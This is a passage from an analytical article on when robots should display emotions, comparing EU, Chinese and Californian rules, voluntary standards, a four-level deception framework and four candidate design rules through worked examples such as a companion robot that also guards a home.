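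The paper gives an example of why such a code can't simply be moved from one setting to another. "I see someone" is good news from a robot searching for survivors and alarming from one guarding a house at night. People in the same emergency may also need opposite displays. Participants in Herdel and Cauchard's drone workshops recognised this when they judged each emotion suitable only in some situations. A robot in a burning building may need to hurry one person towards the stairs while calming another who is waiting for a stretcher. It could speak urgently to the first and quietly to the second, but if it showed a frightened face, both would see it.

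### Soldiers' attachment to bomb-disposal robots

People who do dangerous work with a robot can grow attached to it even if it displays no emotion. In research published in 2013, Julie Carpenter of the University of Washington interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists, who used remote-controlled robots without expressive faces. The specialists called the robots tools, but some named them, and some felt anger or sadness when an explosion destroyed one. They said these feelings did not affect their decisions.

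The interviews are good evidence that such attachment exists, but not of how common it is, because 23 people are too few to represent a whole profession. They are weaker evidence about whether attachment affects decisions, because a specialist may not notice, or may not want to admit, that he waited an extra minute before sending a favourite robot towards a bomb. Sadness after a robot's destruction also doesn't show that anyone hesitated beforehand. People did hesitate to strike the named crawling toy in the experiment, but they had no mission to complete and nobody's life depended on their striking it.

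A bomb-disposal robot is meant to take risks in place of a person, so an emotional display that makes its operators hesitate to use it could defeat its purpose. Researchers could test for this hesitation in training exercises by giving some teams a robot that whimpers when damaged and others the same robot with a plain damage light. They would record how long each team took to send the robot forward and whether anyone went in its place.

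## Laws, standards and proposed rules for choosing by context

The main laws that affect emotional displays, in the European Union, China and California, regulate what companies must tell people, which users they must protect and, in some cases, how far they may pressure people. They do not specify which emotions a machine may show. The laws in all three places may apply to a talking companion robot that begs its owner to stay, but probably none applies to a bomb-disposal robot that whimpers at soldiers.

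### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A robot that cried until a man with dementia bought upgrades he couldn't afford might well meet that test. The bans would not cover a robot whose sad face delayed its owner at the door for a minute, and most of the experimental evidence concerns small effects like this.

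Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), authorities have been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published two weeks before that date, list humanoid robots, robots that work alongside people and robotic companion pets among the systems covered. Physical actions count as interaction, so a robot seal that uses AI to respond to stroking could be covered even if it doesn't speak. A machine that only replays fixed responses is not an AI system under the Act, even if it displays the same emotions.

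Companies don't have to give notice when a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The duty also excludes AI in closed physical environments, such as industrial machinery. Systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime are exempt too, unless the public uses them to report crime. A feed-pushing robot in a barn and a police drone may need no notice. A shopping centre's patrol robot wouldn't qualify for the crime exception just because it is used to detect theft.

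Someone who buys UBTech's U1 may know it is a robot and still believe it is fond of them, and a notice under Article 50 would not correct that belief. The Commission also points out that a system can comply with Article 50 and still break Article 5.

The Act's limits on emotion recognition apply to machines that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Article 5 bans this in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer couldn't use a fruit-carrying robot to read pickers' moods, but the ban wouldn't stop the robot from frowning when they slowed down.

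Where emotion recognition is legal, organisations that use it must tell the people exposed to it. *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the draft guidelines, treats this duty as separate from the one on interactive systems. The Act exempts purely personal use of AI, so a family whose robot reads visitors' faces would not have to warn them under this rule.

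Emotion recognition is also in the Act's high-risk category, which carries heavier duties. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new deadline for emotion recognition systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

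### China

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, address emotional pressure more directly. Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* that the measures encourage such services for childcare and companionship for older people, but forbid companies to foster emotional dependence or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, conclude in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the rules target manipulation through simulated emotion, not emotional expression or a human-like appearance in itself.

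The Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education unless these involve such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, sets out the duties. When a user asks to leave, the company must stop the service promptly and must not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This rule would cover both the chatbot messages that begged people to stay and the more effective ones that hinted at one more thing to say.

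Companies must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them again if they seem dependent on it. After every two hours of continuous use, they must prompt users to watch the time. They may not offer virtual relatives or partners to minors, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help, but the law doesn't require the machine to look sad or concerned. A company that closes a service must warn users in advance if it can, which would have helped the families who owned Moxie.

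The Measures mention text, images, sound and video as ways to provide emotional support, but not movement or touch. They seem to apply to a talking robot such as the U1, whose deliveries were due to begin in September 2026, according to China Daily. It is less clear whether they apply to a silent robot pet, because it may not imitate a person.

段 and colleagues give children's companion toys as a typical example of a robot that raises these concerns, and exclude industrial arms and logistics robots. They argue that a body doesn't necessarily make people more dependent on a machine, because a robot's visible limits leave less to the imagination than text or a voice does. But they think a body does add the risk of physical injury and of recording in private spaces. Their argument about dependence is plausible for a clumsy robot, but they accept that the risks grow as robots become more lifelike.

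In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Measures' definitions and say it is unclear which companies the Measures regulate. This could matter for a robot when one company builds the body and another runs the language model behind its voice. They also want the rules on vulnerable users to consider people's mental condition. The special protections depend mostly on age, so a severely depressed 40-year-old man gets fewer of them than a pensioner in good mental health.

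The fines are small for a large manufacturer. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists fines of up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan if they harm someone's life or health. The larger sum is little more than the price of one full-body U1. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much stronger threat.

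### California

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines them as AI systems that people can communicate with in ordinary language and that give adaptive, human-like responses. To qualify, a system must also be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The text doesn't mention robots or require a screen, so a talking robot like Moxie would probably qualify. Qoobo, a cushion with a tail, would not, because it doesn't use language.

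The law excludes stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A smart speaker could lose this exclusion if its maker added a face that looked hurt when the owner ignored it. Even then, the law would apply only if the speaker also met its main definition.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), the bill was meant to address the risk of emotional manipulation, especially in how chatbots respond to talk of suicide and self-harm. The law requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. They must also disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. If they know a user is a minor, they must always make this disclosure and must suggest a break at least every three hours. These duties only partly match the bill's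 aim, since nothing in the law forbids a chatbot from making an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye.

Users who suffer an injury because a company broke the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) shows that a bill to amend the law's duties was before an Assembly committee in July 2026.

### Principles and standards

Voluntary guidance covers robots more directly than these laws do. The British principles of robotics, which include a warning against deceiving vulnerable users, date from a 2010 workshop and have no legal force. BS 8611, a guide first published by the British Standards Institution in 2016, gives designers a procedure for handling similar concerns. They identify ethical hazards, such as deception or addiction, then assess and reduce the risks much as they would with physical hazards. This procedure is useful for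 comparing contexts because the same sad face could be a low risk on a robot that guides museum visitors and a high risk on one that sells insurance.

IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers "emulated empathy", which includes systems that recognise, respond to or simulate emotions. If a robot detects its owner's sadness and then looks sad, the standard covers both abilities, while the EU's AI Act would deal with them separately. Like BS 8611, IEEE 7014 is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

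Other standards are still in preparation. The HRI4Humanoids working group plans common terms and technical specifications for social behaviour, including distance, touch, gaze, pointing, posture, facial expression, tone of voice and timing, according to its survey for experts, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*. A shared specification could make a frightened posture look the same on robots from different companies, so people would have to learn it only once. It would not by itself determine when a robot should look frightened, and a standard for humanoids would not cover drones or feed pushers.

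China published a system of standards for humanoid robots and other physical AI in 2026. 段 and colleagues present it mainly as a response to physical dangers, such as collisions and robots that fail to stop in an emergency. They also describe a new ethics review process that may require experts to examine companion robots because these robots influence users' emotions.

### Four levels of deception

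Babel and colleagues propose a draft scale of deception, from Level 0 to Level 3, to help designers decide how human a machine should claim to be. It distinguishes claims of humanlikeness (resembling a person in looks or behaviour), agency (having aims of one's own) and selfhood (having feelings or a lasting identity). Each claim builds on the one before, so a machine that claims feelings also claims agency and humanlikeness.

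| Level | What the machine claims | Uses the framework suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | Robot vacuum cleaners, delivery robots, search and rescue robots, and drones |
| 1 | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | Information assistants and service robots for routine procedures |
| 2 | Humanlikeness and agency, without correction | Exercise and nutrition coaches, educational tools for children |
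| 3 | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | Suicide intervention, persuading a chemotherapy patient to take medicine |

Machines belong at Level 0 only if they don't speak or otherwise act human. The framework recommends Level 1 for most uses. Level 2 needs a strong reason, such as helping a child learn, and Level 3 is for rare cases when a life may be at stake. For example, a robot might say "I will miss you if you die" to someone on a ledge, but a companion robot would need a strong reason to say it will miss an owner who is leaving for the weekend.

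The framework's main strength is that it makes designers justify each claim. But it requires informed consent, which is hard to get in the emergencies Level 3 is meant for, because a robot can't discuss risks at length with a stranger on a ledge. Babel and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that the claim could be a temporary measure until a human arrives. However, a lie about feelings might make things worse if the person recognised it.

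They also suggest that Level 3 systems may already be illegal under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. That is too broad, because the article requires actual or likely significant harm, and their example of a vacuum cleaner that loves to vacuum causes none.

### A vacuum cleaner that acts sad

The framework is harder to apply to a machine that never speaks. Suppose a disc-shaped robot vacuum with a full bin turns away from the dirt, creeps back to its dock and slowly dims its light, and its owner thinks it looks sad.

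An ordinary vacuum cleaner is at Level 0, even if its owner names it, because the framework classifies machines by the humanlikeness they claim, not by what people read into them. This vacuum cleaner, however, was designed to look sad. Babel and colleagues say that a speechless machine claims humanlikeness if its movements communicate emotions, so it can't be at Level 0. They don't say which higher level it belongs to.

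There is a case for each of the three levels. Showing sadness could count as Level 3, which covers explicit claims to have feelings, but a dimmed light is hardly explicit, which suggests Level 2. The robot could drop to Level 1 if it reminded people that it was only a machine. It can't say so itself, but its maker could print the reminder on the lid or show it in an app. The robot would still be Level 2 or 3 for a guest who saw neither, even if it was Level 1 for its owner.

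The framework also assumes that a machine has to seem human to express emotion. But a machine can appear to have feelings without seeming human. Qoobo's swinging tail, for example, suggests an animal's pleasure, which people understand because they know cats and dogs. A better scale would have separate grades for how human a machine seems and how strongly it appears to have feelings.

Even a perfect classification would leave out much of what matters, including what a display is used for. The sad movements do little harm at any level if they get the owner to empty the bin. If the maker used the same movements to sell new brushes before the old ones wore out, it would be manipulating the owner, even though the movements would imply the same thing about the robot.

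### Four possible rules

The simplest rule would ban all simulated emotion. The best argument for it is that it would protect people who can't protect themselves, such as a toddler or a guest who never agreed to live with the robot, without relying on a company's judgement of what is harmless. But the ban would depend on a display's form rather than its effect. It would forbid a robot to sound sorry for blocking a doorway, yet allow a chatbot to keep people talking by arousing their curiosity. It would also be hard to enforce, because people see moods in movements that nobody meant to be emotional. An inspector might have to decide whether a drone was moving slowly to seem tired or for some other reason.

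A second rule would allow emotional displays wherever they help the task. Companies would have to show that a display was useful, and a rescue robot could calm a survivor or a robot tutor encourage a child. But a company could follow this rule fully and still use emotion against its customers, because whether a display helps depends on who defines the task. A goodbye that makes users feel guilty may hinder a companion app whose task is to relieve loneliness, but it helps if the task is to keep people in the app.

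Another possibility is a separate rule for each setting, such as warm displays in homes, plain signals on farms and a stern manner in security work. People could learn these rules once, like road signs, so a visitor to any farm would know to watch for lights instead of faces. Regulators could also check them fairly easily. The EU already restricts emotion recognition by setting, banning it in workplaces and schools, where people find it hard to refuse.

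Choosing by setting is difficult because one setting can contain very different tasks and people, as Herdel and Cauchard's workshops on drones showed. A home, for example, may contain both a child's toy and a robot that carries hot soup.

The remaining rule would ask about function, audience and stakes, wherever the machine was. A designer would need to answer three questions.

1. What is the display for? It may show the machine's condition, observe a courtesy, suggest a feeling or get someone to act.
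2. Who will see it? They may include people who did not choose the machine or who may believe that it has feelings.
3. What happens if someone misreads the display, or if the machine is wrong?

This rule is based on the features that make a display useful or harmful. A whimper that stops people from switching off a faulty machine is wrong for the same reason in a kitchen and in a barn. Existing laws use parts of this approach. The EU's Article 5 takes into account people's vulnerabilities and the likely harm, and China's Measures combine a ban on manipulation with extra protection for children and older people.

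The strongest objection to this rule is that it leaves too much to judgement. Two honest designers could disagree about the same robot, and a dishonest one could describe a guilt trip as a courtesy. People would also find it harder to know what to expect from an unfamiliar machine than if each setting had its own rule.

Outside review could reduce the problem. According to Latham & Watkins, companies in China must assess the safety of a human-like service and report to provincial regulators before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A regulator could use the same procedure to ask who sees a robot's displays and how they respond. This would take small companies time and money, and a company's own report would need checking against tests with real users.

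### Three machines

The four rules disagree most about machines whose purpose is partly emotional, and least about machines that just need to do a job.

| Rule | Home companion | Feed-pushing robot | Patrol drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated emotion | Neutral face and voice | Lights and beeps | Neutral voice |
| Emotion wherever it helps the task | Whatever relieves loneliness, or whatever keeps the owner engaged | Lights and beeps, unless a face proves more useful | Anger, if it drives people away |
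| A rule for each setting | Warm displays | Lights and beeps | Stern manner |
| Function, audience and stakes | Friendly greetings, but no sad goodbyes | Lights and beeps | Serious, factual voice |

Banning simulated emotion in home companion robots would remove much of what their owners paid for, but a rule that allowed warm displays in every home might also let a robot look sad when someone leaves. A rule based on a display's function could distinguish a smile that greets the returning owner from a sad face that pressures someone to stay. "I missed you" falls between them. An adult who treats it as a game may reasonably choose to hear it, but the robot's maker should leave it off by default because a child or a person with dementia may take it literally. If the owner's mother has dementia and later moves in, the family should review the settings, even though the robot is in the same home.

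All four rules give the same advice for the feed-pushing robot, as long as nobody has shown that a face works better than a lamp. Their advice would differ if a farmer painted a smile on the robot for a school visit. Someone who judged only by the task might see no harm in the smile, since it doesn't change how the robot pushes feed. Someone who also considered the audience would worry that children might walk up to the robot. The farmer could leave the smile off, or switch the robot off during the visit and let the children see it up close.

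A rule about emotion could ban the patrol drone's angry face but would not stop the drone from hovering outside someone's bedroom. A rule based only on the task would allow the angry face if it cleared a railway yard faster. A stern manner for all security work would be safer than anger, but it would suit a trespassing thief better than a crying child. Under the rule based on function, audience and stakes, the drone would begin by stating facts useful to both, and could then speak more gently if a human operator saw that the person was a child.

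### A companion that also guards the house

Suppose a family buys a robot that chats and greets people at the door during the day. At night, the same robot patrols the ground floor with a camera and alerts the parents if it finds an intruder. At two one morning, it detects someone in the dark kitchen.

A rule for homes requires a robot to be warm, while a rule for security work requires it to be stern. Both rules apply to a robot guarding a home, so its location can't determine how it should treat someone it finds in the kitchen. A cheerful welcome would be absurd if the person is a burglar, but a harsh challenge would be cruel if he is a grandfather with dementia who has come down for a glass of water.

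Setting the robot to follow the home rule by day and the security rule at night would fail when a burglar came during the day or a teenager came home late. A defender of setting-based rules could reply that the kitchen becomes a security setting whenever a stranger is in it. But the robot would then be choosing its manner by who was there and what it was trying to do, which is a rule based on audience and function rather than setting.

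A ban on simulated emotion works better at night than the setting-based rule. The robot would use the same neutral voice for everyone, so it would never threaten the grandfather by mistake, but it also couldn't greet him warmly during the day. A rule based only on the task might favour a threatening display if it scared off burglars, but the robot would probably threaten family members more often, since they are the people most likely to walk through the kitchen at night.

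A designer who considers function, audience and stakes should plan for the robot not knowing at first whom it has found. It could turn on a light, calmly say that it has alerted the parents, and ask who is there. This wouldn't harm the grandfather, and it would let a burglar know that someone was aware of him. Once the robot recognised the grandfather, its familiar daytime face and voice might help settle him. If it couldn't recognise the person, it should keep the neutral manner and leave the decision to the parents.

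The parents need a different message, such as a phone alert with a picture from the kitchen. If the robot cried out in fear, a parent who was fond of it might run downstairs to protect it and meet the burglar. Nobody has tested this, but a designer should have to rule it out before giving a guard robot a frightened voice.

The two jobs also share a camera and a memory. A daughter might confide in the robot after school and then find that it has reported to her parents what time she came home. Her parents may be entitled to know, but the robot's friendliness during the day could have led her to expect it to keep her secrets. The robot should therefore show the same visible sign whenever it records, whatever its expression, and its maker should keep private conversations out of the security reports.

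The law could treat the robot's work as a guard differently from its work as a companion. According to *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether California's law covers it, unless an exemption applies. The law might therefore still cover the robot's companion features even if it is sold as a guard. China's rule that a companion must stop when the user asks is sensible for a conversation at the front door, but the alarm must keep working even if an intruder tells it to stop.
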